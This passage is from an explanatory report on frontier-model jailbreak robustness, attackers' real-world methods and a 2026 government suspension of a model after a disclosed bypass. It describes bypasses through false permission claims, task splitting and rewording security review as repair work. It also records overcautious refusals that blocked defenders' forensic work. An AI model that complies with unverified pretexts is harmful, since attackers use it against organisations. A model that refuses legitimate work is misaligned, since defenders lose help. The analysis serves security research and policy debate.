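|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

The costs assume an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software, so they are more useful for comparing models than for estimating what an attack would cost. The result is still strong evidence that publishing a weakness is not enough to get it fixed. All four companies could read the same papers and forums, but only two had blocked the attacks described there. The defences were also public, and according to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), every weakness FAR.AI found belongs to a known class of attack that some developers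 already defend against.

Publishing a weakness can also lead to a very narrow fix. Timm and colleagues expected companies to have blocked the exact prompts that circulate widely, so they rewrote the techniques instead of copying them. The same ideas often still worked when reworded. This matters particularly for persuasion, because rewording an appeal takes no technical skill.

Improvement within one company can be just as narrow. Among the expert's combinations, Grok 4.3 had ten universal jailbreaks for biology and Grok 4.5 had none. In the other four areas, Grok 4.5 had about as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3, or more.

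Barton-Cooper and Gleave think that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, but in Gleave's experience companies set their own timetables and don't guarantee that they will act. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed a universal jailbreak to the developer of Grok and received only an automated reply. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that outside pressure explains why Anthropic's reporting channel is more open for cybersecurity, where the US government had intervened, than for biological or chemical weapons. Similar pressure might also explain why some companies block more jailbreaks than others, but so might differences in money, staff and priorities, and four companies are too few to separate these explanations.

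### How much effort a bypass takes

AISI measures safeguards by how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two leading models released six months apart. For requests about biological misuse, the experts needed 10 minutes to find one in the earlier model and more than seven hours in the later one, roughly 40 times as long. AISI had still found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested.

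In the 10-minute result, the specialists used an attack that was already public, and the model's developer had not fixed the weakness it exploited. For the later model, the specialists had to invent a new attack, which suggests that its developer had dealt with the obvious public ones.

But AISI does not name the two models, and they may come from different companies, so some of the 40-fold increase could reflect differences between developers rather than progress over time. Xander Davies, who leads AISI's red team (the specialists who attack systems to test them), said in his conference talk *State of Jailbreaks* that the latest models from some companies took about 30 minutes to jailbreak and those from others about five hours.

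The measurements from 2026 concern cyberattacks. AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied, according to the technology news site The Decoder. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but AISI could not verify how well the final version worked. For GPT-5.6, AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch, some within hours, according to a summary by the security company Penligent. The testers had much more access than an ordinary user would.

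Breaking the model took seven hours in 2025 and six in 2026, but this does not show that progress stopped. The subject was different, the attackers may have had different access, and they had another year of practice. Davies says that his team develops more sophisticated attacks whenever the defences improve. If attacks and defences improve at the same rate, the time needed stays the same, even though a newcomer would find the model much harder to break.

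All of FAR.AI's attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol failed, but AISI got past its safeguards in every round of testing. Both results can be true because FAR.AI left out attacks that adapt to the model's replies, and 1,500 attacks are a small sample. Finding no successful attacks in 1,000 random combinations is statistically compatible with a success rate of up to about 0.4%. FAR.AI's techniques can be combined in more than 100 million ways, so several hundred thousand combinations could still work.

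People also adapt when they persuade, trying something else after a refusal. Cisco, the networking company, reports that attacks succeeded more often over a whole conversation than in a single message. The success rate rose from 2.7% to 24.7% on GPT-5.4 and from 18.1% to 73.4% on Gemini 3 Pro. A company that trains its model to resist a published prompt and tests only that prompt would miss most of these conversational attacks.

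### The model or the layers around it

AISI credits companies' work on defences, more than greater capability, for making models harder to break. In data from a public attack competition, capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness. Davies's team needed about five hours to break one model's safeguards on biology and 10 minutes on other harmful subjects, as one would expect if the developer had added extra protection for biology.

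OpenAI's figures for GPT-5.6 fit this pattern. In the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the model without its outer safeguards scores about the same as GPT-5.1. On difficult requests, the share of safe answers fell from 95.5% to 93.4% for violent crime and from 99.0% to 98.7% for nonviolent crime. Scores for hate improved, while those for gore got worse. However, the cyber safeguards around GPT-5.6 Sol blocked about ten times more potentially harmful activity than those around earlier models.

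The next model, GPT-6 Astra, improved in a different way, because OpenAI put more work into the model's own refusals. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), Astra refused 91.5% of requests on a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Developers can evidently strengthen either part, although OpenAI wrote and ran these tests itself, and they cover only cybersecurity.

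APE's results don't separate the effects of training and outer safeguards as cleanly. In 2025 FAR.AI accessed OpenAI's models through OpenAI's own service, and Anthropic's and Google's models through Google's cloud platform, so some outer safeguards may have been running. The near-zero rates probably come mostly from training, since the strongest classifiers focus on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The large change in Gemini 3 Pro's results between reasoning settings also seems to come from the model itself.

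Whichever part a company strengthens, some legitimate users will be inconvenienced. OpenAI acknowledges that GPT-5.6's safeguards interfere with harmless requests, and lets users retry them on a less capable model. The tenfold increase covers "potentially harmful" activity, so it includes an unknown number of mistakes. For Astra, OpenAI expected more friction at launch than it ultimately wants, and warned that its checks might stop defensive security work or tasks with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. Anthropic accepted similar friction with the classifier it added to Fable 5 after Amazon's report.

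In OpenAI's biology tests, Astra handled severe requests more safely but also made about twice as many unnecessary refusals. Most people would accept that tradeoff for biological weapons. The choice is harder for persuasion, because a propagandist and a debating coach may make the same request. FAR.AI counts it as progress that GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 now sometimes refuse to argue for a conspiracy theory, but a teacher who wants an example for a class on misinformation may disagree.

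## What attackers were already saying to models

The main argument against publishing a working method is that it gives attackers something new. Whether it does depends on what they were already doing. Most public evidence of that comes from AI companies' descriptions of the misuse they have caught. In August 2026, Cisco's threat-research group, Cisco Talos, published an analysis of AI conversations recovered from attackers' own machines.

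### The logs that attackers left exposed

AI coding tools such as Claude Code, Codex and Cursor save a log of the user's prompts on the machine where they run. According to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026), attackers exposed these logs online through lapses in their own security, so researchers could see conversations that no AI company had chosen to report.

Cisco Talos describes "a significant corpus" of files without giving a total, but it does count the sessions in some cases: five from a bulk-mail operation, 64 from a Portuguese-speaking security tester, and two very long ones in which a Chinese-speaking operator's assistant took more than 4,200 actions. In another case, the researchers recovered the operator's instruction files and stolen data but no conversation.

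The analysis sorted the activity by purpose into three groups: writing malicious software, expanding criminal operations such as fraud, and looking for security flaws. It did not group the activity by whether the model refused or what changed its answer, so it gives no compliance rate to compare with the Wharton figures.

Its main finding is that most of the attackers got the models to comply without sophisticated techniques, usually by just saying they had permission. Many claimed to own the equipment they were targeting, and others said the work was part of a hacking competition or a bounty programme. The models often accepted these claims without proof. Some attackers also used methods that have little to do with persuasion, such as splitting up the work so that no single request looked harmful.

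In the bulk-mail case, the model first warned that the operator's plan to email people who had never signed up was close to phishing. It reversed that assessment after the operator made a single unverified claim about where the addresses had come from. It also supplied an excuse for the suspicious names of the address lists, which the operator had not offered and the data contradicted.

Talos concludes that guardrails accomplished little even when they engaged, but its cases include refusals that held. One model asked an apparent novice for proof of authorisation before it would test a company's systems. Another refused to run an exploit against a live website or build a form for stealing passwords, although the same operator got help with attacks in other conversations after briefly claiming ownership. Without counts, we can't tell how typical either outcome was.

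The sample is also biased, since it includes only attackers careless enough to expose their files. It probably also misses people who gave up after a refusal, because they would have had fewer files to expose. Some of the people in the logs may not be attackers. Talos judged at least one to be a legitimate bounty hunter, and in other cases could not tell whether the operator had a client or had invented one. The logs concern computer crime, so they contain no evidence about requests for drugs or weapons.

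*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Its sample has a different bias, since it includes only attackers the company caught. About 69% of the accounts had used Claude to develop tools for attacks, mostly malware. The share of accounts that Anthropic rated as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of that period to 56% in the second, though better detection may explain part of the increase. These figures cover what attackers wanted from the model but not how they got past its refusals.

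Google provides some independent support for the Talos finding. iTnews' *State-sponsored threat actors abuse Gemini AI, Google says* reports on attackers who posed as students in hacking competitions, one of the pretexts in the Talos logs.

### Why a claim of permission works

Claiming to own a server differs somewhat from the persuasion in the Wharton experiments, because many of these requests would be legitimate if the claim were true. A locksmith faces the same problem when a customer says he has lost his keys. The model may be responding sensibly to the evidence and going wrong because the user lied. That fits the explanation based on who is asking better than it fits the parahuman one.

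The Chinese-speaking operator often encouraged the assistant, as a friendly colleague might. Talos does not report whether this changed any of its answers. The logs support the idea that ordinary talk can get past refusals, but they are weak evidence that Cialdini's principles matter in real attacks.

Training a model to resist flattery would not stop someone who lies about owning a server. Nick Biasini, a senior technical leader at Talos, told Axios that he had hoped for more protection, but that models were "in a tough spot" because they also have to help people who look for vulnerabilities for a living. Checking credentials outside the conversation would help more, and Guru and colleagues report that Anthropic now sends some riskier requests through a verification programme for defenders.

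Refusing more often would also stop some attackers, but it would hinder defenders. In July 2026 the AI company Hugging Face was investigating a breach when its main cloud model refused to analyse the forensic data, which delayed the response. A month later Cisco Talos, which had criticised guardrails for stopping so little, cited the episode as an example of a "safety penalty". Both criticisms can be fair, since a model that cannot check users' claims will help some attackers and refuse some defenders.

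### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected an espionage operation that used a similar lie, which it attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the operators said they worked for legitimate security firms and convinced Claude that it was helping with defensive testing. They also split the work into small tasks that each looked routine.

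The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions. In the intrusion at one technology company, the operators had Claude search internal databases and sort the stolen material by intelligence value. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps.

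The cover story worked on the model, but the sustained activity eventually triggered detection. Anthropic then spent ten days mapping the operation, banning accounts as it found them and notifying affected organisations. Monitoring caught activity that the model had failed to refuse, but only after some of the intrusions had succeeded.

Anthropic is the main source here, and *Anthropic Cyberattack Report Sparks Controversy*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that independent security researchers disputed the company's account of an unprecedented automated attack. Anthropic acknowledged that Claude often overstated its results and sometimes made them up, so the attackers had to check its work. Its claim that they used a false professional identity is easier to believe, because Talos and Google have seen similar pretexts.

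### Trim's tutorial and tool

Some attackers also teach each other. *How One Threat Actor Turned Frontier AI Into an Offensive Platform* (Maor, 2026) describes a Russian-speaking member of a criminal forum who called himself Trim. Maor works for Cato Networks, which sells security services. He writes that Trim joined the forum on 13 March 2026 with a tutorial on six ways past Claude Opus's safeguards, though *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform* (Mascellino, 2026) gives the date as 31 March. Some of the six methods rely on telling the model a false story.

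On 21 June Trim returned with an automated scanner that looks for weaknesses in websites. It combined Claude Opus 4.8 with a second AI model and 14 conventional scanning tools. He offered free access to the first 50 testers and looked for partners to help him make money from it.

It is unclear how much harm followed. Maor names no victims, and the claims about how well the techniques worked are Trim's own. Trim said he wrote the tutorial to build a reputation, which gave him a reason to exaggerate. He also recommended other models when Claude still refused, so the techniques evidently did not always work. Another forum member confirmed the methods, but that falls short of independent testing.

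Trim was advertising on a forum that security companies watch, so nobody had to detect him the way Anthropic detected the spies. Neither Maor nor Mascellino mentions a ban or any other response from Anthropic.

### From a compliant answer to harm

In all these cases a model gave help that it arguably should have refused. What came of that help varied a great deal.

| Case | How the operator got help | Recorded result |
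|---|---|---|
| Tool for flooding websites with traffic (Talos) | Said he was testing his own network | A basic working tool and apparent control of nearly 2,000 Android TVs, but no recorded attack |
| Password attacks on websites (Talos) | Short claims of ownership in some sessions | About 1.9 million passwords tried in one attack, none successful |
| Intrusion into camera platforms (Talos) | Said it was a hacking competition | Access to recordings from real cameras |
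| Attacks on Telegram apps (Talos) | Switched to an uncensored model after refusals | A stolen database of more than 1,300 users |
| Theft of passwords and source code (Talos) | Unknown | Data from 54 systems |
| Espionage campaign (Anthropic) | Posed as security staff | A handful of confirmed intrusions, with data stolen |
| Trim's scanner (Maor) | Techniques from his own tutorial | No named victims |

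The 54 systems are the most concrete harm in the Axios article, but Talos recovered no conversation in that case, and persuasion may have played no part in it. In the Telegram case, the attacker spent a long time trying to persuade a model, failed, and did the damage with an uncensored one. The camera case is the clearest example in the Talos analysis of a false pretext and real harm occurring together. The espionage campaign is even stronger evidence, because Anthropic describes both the lie and the thefts that followed.

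Even in those two cases, it is hard to say how much the attackers gained from the model, because that depends on what they could have done without it. A state-backed group could presumably have done a good deal. Cisco Talos found that novices built things that technically worked but could not improve them, while experienced attackers built very effective tools.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) gives a more worrying picture. In one case, a single French-speaking hacktivist used Claude to gain access to at least 14 of 42 targets, including organisations linked to European political parties. Anthropic argues that AI has closed much of the gap between lone operators and well-resourced groups. But Anthropic chose its most notable cases, while Talos also described attackers who failed. The two accounts may therefore cover different parts of the same population of attackers.

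### The laboratory trial

A model's answer is probably further from causing harm in biology, where someone has to carry out the work by hand. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong, Kleinman and colleagues tested this with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use only the internet. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked without guidance on tasks that simulate the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence.

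The models ran without safety classifiers, so participants were roughly in the position of someone who had already bypassed them. Access to the models made no significant difference to the main result. Four people with AI (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five without it (6.6%).

The models often recommended the wrong DNA sequences and materials for one task, and novices would have had trouble noticing the errors. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. People who used the models more did no better at growing cells, the task with enough successes for a comparison.

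The trial is good evidence that a cooperative model does not automatically turn a novice into a competent biologist, but much weaker evidence that the models made no difference. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Participants with AI were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. An analysis done after the results were in suggested that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

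*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested novices on biology problems they could solve at a computer, and access to AI raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. A model can apparently improve a novice's written answers a great deal without making a comparable difference in the laboratory.

Hong and colleagues do not treat their result as a worst-case estimate, and it may not hold for newer models. Nearly all the models in the trial came out before July 2025. Later ones may make fewer of the mistakes that held participants back, and people have had more practice using them. In its September 2026 report, Anthropic said its 2025 models were well below the level at which they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biology, but that for current models the evidence is "no longer certain". The trial also tested only novices, and a trained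 biologist might recognise a wrong answer and ask a better question.

The result also doesn't carry over to computer crime, where the model's answer may itself be a working program that an AI agent can run. The drug requests in the Wharton study are closer to the laboratory case, because someone still has to do the chemistry.

### Whether published methods reach attackers

There appears to be no documented case of an attacker using a persuasion method taken from a research paper. The nearest is a January 2025 report in Fortune (2025) that Google had seen a group try several publicly available jailbreak prompts on Gemini, hoping to get an attack tool. Computer Weekly described a "handful" of such attempts, all requiring little effort. In one, Gemini supplied simple conversion code and then refused the next request. Attackers do copy public prompts, but these achieved little, and prompts circulate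 on forums and social media as well as in papers.

Attackers also trade methods. In June 2026 the security company ZeroFox found someone on a Telegram channel claiming to have jailbreaks for nearly all the major models. Trim's tutorial served the same market, and its readers didn't need an academic journal to learn how to jailbreak a model.

The evidence that published software reaches attackers is much clearer. The operator who took data from 54 systems started with public code for exploiting a known flaw. Anthropic found that several operations, including the hacktivist's, used publicly available programs that organise AI agents for attacks, or tools derived from them. Trim said he adapted a leaked copy of Fable 5's standing instructions for his scanner less than two weeks after Anthropic released the model.

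Attackers seem to reuse whatever saves them work. That supports Zeng and colleagues' decision to publish their taxonomy but withhold the program that wrote the prompts. The complete prompts that the Wharton researchers printed fall between the two. Anyone can paste them into a chat window, but an attacker who gets help by claiming to own a server has little reason to use them.

The lack of a documented case is not strong evidence that it never happens, because someone who learned a principle from a paper would probably put it in their own words, and nobody reading the log could tell where it came from. Talos published its analysis more than two years after the persuasion taxonomy and about a year after the first Wharton study, so some of the attackers could have read about either. But people were lying about having permission long before chat models existed, and few of the attackers probably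 needed to get the idea from a paper.

If attackers already persuade models this easily, a paper on persuasion adds little for them. Their success also means the weakness is causing real damage, which makes fixing it more urgent, but that urgency is not necessarily a reason to publish. Anthropic described the spies' cover story publicly in November 2025, and Talos still found a model accepting an unverified claim in the bulk-mail operation of 2026. Developers already knew that people lie to their models, but they lacked a reliable way to check what people claimed.

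The argument that publication does little harm also applies only to models that accept a simple lie. Once models stop accepting one, attackers will have more use for a list of alternatives. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on Fable 5 or its more capable Mythos models in the period to August 2026, and ZeroFox found no one offering a jailbreak for Fable 5 on Telegram in June 2026. Anthropic can report only the misuse it detects, and attackers may have preferred easier models. Still, a published method that worked on Fable 5 could have given them something they did not already have.

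## The Fable 5 report and the government order of June 2026

Within days of Fable 5's release, researchers at Amazon got past part of its safeguards. They didn't publish the method, but Amazon reported the bypass to Anthropic and then to the US government. About a day after the government learned of it, the model was unavailable to everyone.

### From release to withdrawal

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June 2026. They share one underlying model, which Anthropic considers better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and only vetted partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive security work, could use it. Fable 5 was for the general public, so Anthropic gave it deliberately overcautious cybersecurity classifiers. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to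 suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reported that the company, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and outside firms had tested these safeguards for thousands of hours without finding a universal jailbreak.

Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and helped create the Pentagon's first bug bounty, read the Amazon report after Anthropic sent her a copy. She writes in *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that the researchers used open-source code with known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems, but it helped when the researchers reworded the request as ordinary repair work. They then turned its output into scripts for testing the repairs, which took several steps and was done partly by hand. Anthropic adds that in one case the model wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw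 (a proof of concept).

Amazon promptly told Anthropic about the finding, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026). On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did that day. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

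At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter required a government licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could use either model anywhere in the world. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone that night. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called Lutnick after realising that the order effectively meant taking the models offline. Lutnick told him that this was the goal, a US official said in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026).

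### Why a change of wording matters

The Amazon researchers took an ordinary security task and described it differently. They used no flattery, claim of authority or false story, and their method doesn't match any of Cialdini's seven principles.

The case is still relevant to persuasion because the wording of a request changed what the model would do. The Wharton control prompts had already accidentally shown the same sensitivity to wording. Training a model only to resist social pressure would not have stopped the Amazon technique.

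Rewording is in one respect harder to defend against than the false claims of ownership in the Cisco Talos logs. A company could in principle check whether someone owns a system, but a request to repair code contains no claim to check, and an attacker and a defender could send exactly the same message.

It is also debatable whether the researchers bypassed anything. Moussouris wrote on her company's site that this was "not a guardrail bypass" but the most valuable thing a model can do for defenders. Yet Emerging Pictures' *Cybersecurity Experts Warn US Ban on Anthropic's Most Advanced AI Models* quotes her telling TechCrunch that the method "is a guardrail bypass technique". The two statements can be reconciled. Fable 5 refused one wording and accepted another, so the researchers did get around a refusal, but they may not have reached anything dangerous by doing so. The main technical disagreement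 between Anthropic and the government was over whether they had.

### The government's concern and Anthropic's answer

Lutnick warned in his letter of an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could obtain or use the models, Freifeld reported for Reuters. An administration official told Axios that the government did not see other companies' models as the same kind of threat, because none surpassed the level Mythos had set.

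That suggests officials cared less about what Amazon's researchers had obtained than about what someone else might. Fable 5 has the same underlying abilities as Mythos 5, and its safeguards keep the public from using them. If one simple rewording got past a safeguard, another might produce more harmful output.

In response, Anthropic tested what the researchers had obtained. It found that many less capable models, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. All eight models it tried could also produce the same proof of concept, including Claude Haiku 4.5, the small model from the Wharton study. Anthropic concluded that the technique had exposed no abilities unique to Mythos.

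These tests are good evidence that the Amazon results gave attackers little or no help beyond what other available tools already offer. They are weaker evidence about the technique's limits, because code with known or planted flaws is suitable for testing whether a model will cooperate, but not for measuring the most it could find. To measure that, a tester would have to use the same rewording on code with undiscovered flaws and compare Fable 5 with weaker models.

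The government says it did its own assessment. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026). He pointed to the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) as the body that does such assessments. He said the order had not gone through an interagency review and that none was required. In a letter of 18 June, published by the Office of Representative Liccardo (2026), four House members had already asked Lutnick for the technical evaluations. They also asked whether other models had the same capability and whether the department had tested them all against one standard.

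The bypass may not have been the only reason for the order. Albergotti (2026), in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, cites a person familiar with the matter who said officials suspected a China-linked group had accessed Mythos. Anthropic said the White House never raised this when they discussed the order. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency (NSA) was pressing for emergency controls before Fable 5 came out. According to the Post, Anthropic had damaged officials' trust by adding about 50 organisations to an agreed list of 111 that would get access to Mythos.

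If those reports are right, Amazon's finding prompted a decision that some officials already wanted. That would help explain why the order also covered Mythos 5, which was never open to the public. It would also make the case a poor guide to how the government would treat a similar bypass in a model from a company it trusted.

*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, explains that before the order, the department had never treated an AI model itself as a controlled technology. In opinions published since 2009, the department had also held that using software remotely does not count as exporting it. A Fable 5 customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that the order exceeded the government's powers.

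### The objections from security experts

On Sunday 14 June a group led by Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, published an open letter titled "On Transparent AI Cyber Protections". It had more than 40 signatures by that evening and nearly 150 two days later. The signatories asked the government to lift the order, arguing that it took the best tools away from defenders while attackers could keep using other models. According to SC Media, a security trade publication, they also said the bypass only allowed secure code review, which they did not consider an offensive capability.

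In Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026), Stamos said the White House appeared to be alarmed by Fable 5's ability to write proofs of concept, which can give attackers a blueprint but also help security teams protect their systems. He said only the Mythos models could turn these into fully autonomous attacks, and that nobody could give Fable 5 the whole Linux kernel (the core of a widely used operating system) and ask for every security flaw in it.

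Moussouris objected mainly to the idea that Anthropic could fix the problem. A model has to find flaws in code to repair them, so in her view any filter that stops the technique will also make the model worse at repairs. She expected that within months, foreign and openly downloadable models beyond the reach of US export controls would match Fable 5.

The number of signatures is weaker evidence than it looks, because Moussouris wrote that her colleagues had not yet read the Amazon report. Moussouris had read it, but at Anthropic's invitation, and Stamos had spoken with technical staff involved. The signers' argument about defenders doesn't depend on the report, because it is based on how security teams use these models every day. Their view of how serious the bypass was depends much more on the few people who had seen the report.

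Anthropic and its supporters also disagreed about how good the models are at finding and exploiting flaws. The signatories called Mythos-class models "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at this, whereas Anthropic says Mythos 5 does it more effectively than any other model. If Anthropic is right, the government had more reason to worry about the safeguards on Fable 5 than the signatories acknowledged.

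Some of the critics were open to government control. Senator Mark Warner told CyberScoop (*Cybersecurity experts don't think Anthropic's Fable 5 presents a unique threat*) that export restrictions on leading models might sometimes be justified, but only under clear rules and consistent standards. Anthropic similarly said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law.

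### How the company and officials dealt with each other

Accounts conflict about what happened on the Friday of the order. Many come from unnamed people on one side or the other who spoke to Axios, including for *They screwed us* (2026). David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, gave his version in a public post, which Nolan (2026) summarises in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*.

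| Point in dispute | Officials | Anthropic and people close to it |
|---|---|---|
| The release | Anthropic knew that a jailbreak could happen and released the model anyway | The government explicitly approved the release |
| The warning | Officials spent hours asking the company to act | A call at 1 p.m. gave the company 90 minutes and no details of the threat |
| The response | Amodei refused to fix the bypass or withdraw the model | The company thought the bypass minor but did not refuse to resolve it |

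Both versions of the response could be partly true. Amodei apparently told officials that the bypass was narrow and that other models could do the same things. A company can make that argument and still be willing to work on a fix, but an official who wants the model withdrawn by mid-afternoon may take it as a refusal.

The timing supports the officials on withdrawal, because the models stayed online past the 90-minute deadline and came down only after the letter arrived. It favours Anthropic on the fix, because the company had known about the finding for three days at most, and a remedy that the government would accept took more than two weeks to produce. In practice, Anthropic could have met a demand to fix the bypass within 90 minutes only by withdrawing the model.

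The claim that the government approved the release is harder to assess. Anthropic says US officials helped test the safeguards beforehand, and a source close to the company told Axios that the government did not object when it learned of the release date, which is weaker than approval. Even approval would not have covered a bypass nobody had found yet, although Anthropic had said publicly that some jailbreaks were likely.

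### The return of the models

Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington that weekend, but the talks had stalled by Tuesday. Herrera and Nolan cite press accounts that officials insisted on guardrails nobody could bypass, which many experts consider impossible with current methods.

The government first relaxed the order on 26 June, when Lutnick let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of trusted organisations. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that the list covered more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. The model with fewer safeguards therefore returned before the one with more. This makes sense if the main risk lies in who uses the model, because these users had passed a check outside the conversation and did not have to convince the model of anything.

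Fable 5 took a few days longer. A US official told Axios that CAISI and the NSA had judged Anthropic's first changes inadequate, which led to further fixes. Anthropic, however, says that CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". These accounts could both be true, since safeguards can be very strong overall and still not block this particular technique well enough for the government. The controls ended on 30 June, and Anthropic restored public access to Fable 5 on 1 July.

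Anthropic's main technical change was a new classifier, which blocks the technique in the Amazon report in over 99% of cases. When it blocks a request, the user sees a notice and the request goes to Opus 4.8 instead. Anthropic says that in the few cases that get through, the model may give some information, but not enough detail to help an attacker.

The 99% figure applies to one technique. As Tom's Hardware points out, Fable 5 can still identify the flaws in the Amazon report, and the filter only detects the request and reroutes it. Someone who words the request differently enough might get past the filter, as the Amazon researchers did with the previous one.

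The rerouting also shows that the original results posed little risk. Anthropic found in its own tests that Opus 4.8 can find the same flaws and write the same proof of concept, so a user whose request is blocked may get much the same answer from the weaker model. The classifier is more useful if it also stops people from using the technique on harder problems, where Fable 5 would do better than Opus 4.8. Anthropic found no sign that the technique worked on such problems, so this would protect against a possible future attack.

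Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, adding to a safety margin that was already larger than in any of its earlier launches. It did not say how many more, so nobody outside the company can weigh the extra false alarms against the benefit. Moussouris, in Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, argued that the organisations most in need of help would suffer most, because few of them will ever qualify for Mythos 5. She also thought that every US developer was now under pressure to adopt oversensitive filters to avoid a similar government order.

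Anthropic also made commitments that covered much more than the Amazon technique. It promised government testers expanded early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, along with staff and computing power for joint research. It also promised to notify officials quickly when it identifies a significant jailbreak, and to share its misuse reports with them before publication. It began work on a severity scale for jailbreaks and opened a reporting programme for Fable 5.

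Anthropic has promised to notify officials about significant jailbreaks, so anyone who reports one to the company should now expect it to tell the government, whether or not they would have chosen to.

### What the case means for private reporting

The report stayed private, which people debating whether to publish jailbreaks usually treat as the cautious choice. But a model that Anthropic said it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people still went offline worldwide.

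The method did not stay private for long either. By acting so visibly on a secret report, the government gave both sides a reason to explain what was in it. Anthropic described the method in general terms on the night of the order, and the following Monday Moussouris published its central wording to show how harmless she thought it was. Anthropic had no accepted fix yet. The risk was small because Fable 5 was offline and other models often needed no bypass, but a more dangerous technique could have become public in the same way.

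Amazon took the first step of coordinated disclosure by telling Anthropic, the model's developer, but Anthropic then had days rather than months to respond. It is unclear whether Amazon meant to shorten that time. The sources who spoke to Herrera and Nolan described an unplanned remark on a call, while a source quoted by Politico said the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model. Amazon said only that governments often seek its advice on security risks and that it does not discuss the details.

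Some evidence suggests that the episode could discourage reporting, but it is thin. An Amazon engineer told Herrera and Nolan that employees were joking that the company had "snitched" on Anthropic, and others regretted never having had a chance to use Fable 5. ComplianceHub.Wiki's *When a Jailbreak Becomes a National-Security Event* now advises professional testers to treat their jailbreak findings as controlled information by default. Ben Murphy, a fellow at the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that AI companies might become less open with the government. None of this shows that anyone has withheld a report, and Murphy's warning concerns developers more than outside finders. Still, researchers who depend on a model at work have a reason to hesitate if reporting a flaw could cause everyone to lose access to it.

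The case could also encourage reports, particularly to officials, since Amazon's warning led to action within a day. But most people who find jailbreaks cannot speak directly to the Treasury Secretary, as Jassy could. Under an executive order of 2 June, the government was setting up a clearinghouse for vulnerabilities that might give them a way to reach officials. It would probably handle reports of jailbreaks too, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026).

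Companies now also have a less welcome incentive to report flaws to the government, since a report can take a competitor's product off the market. Amazon does not seem to have acted on this incentive. It had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, and Jassy told Bessent he was worried about the cyber capabilities of every leading developer's models. Another company might have fewer reasons not to use a report against a competitor.

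It will be hard to tell which effect is stronger. Reporting has not stopped. Kuszmar published his account a month after the order, and in December a researcher was still pressing Anthropic about unanswered reports. Comparing the number of reports before and after June would help, but Anthropic opened its new programme just as Fable 5 returned, which alone could have raised the number.

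## A scale for rating how serious a bypass is

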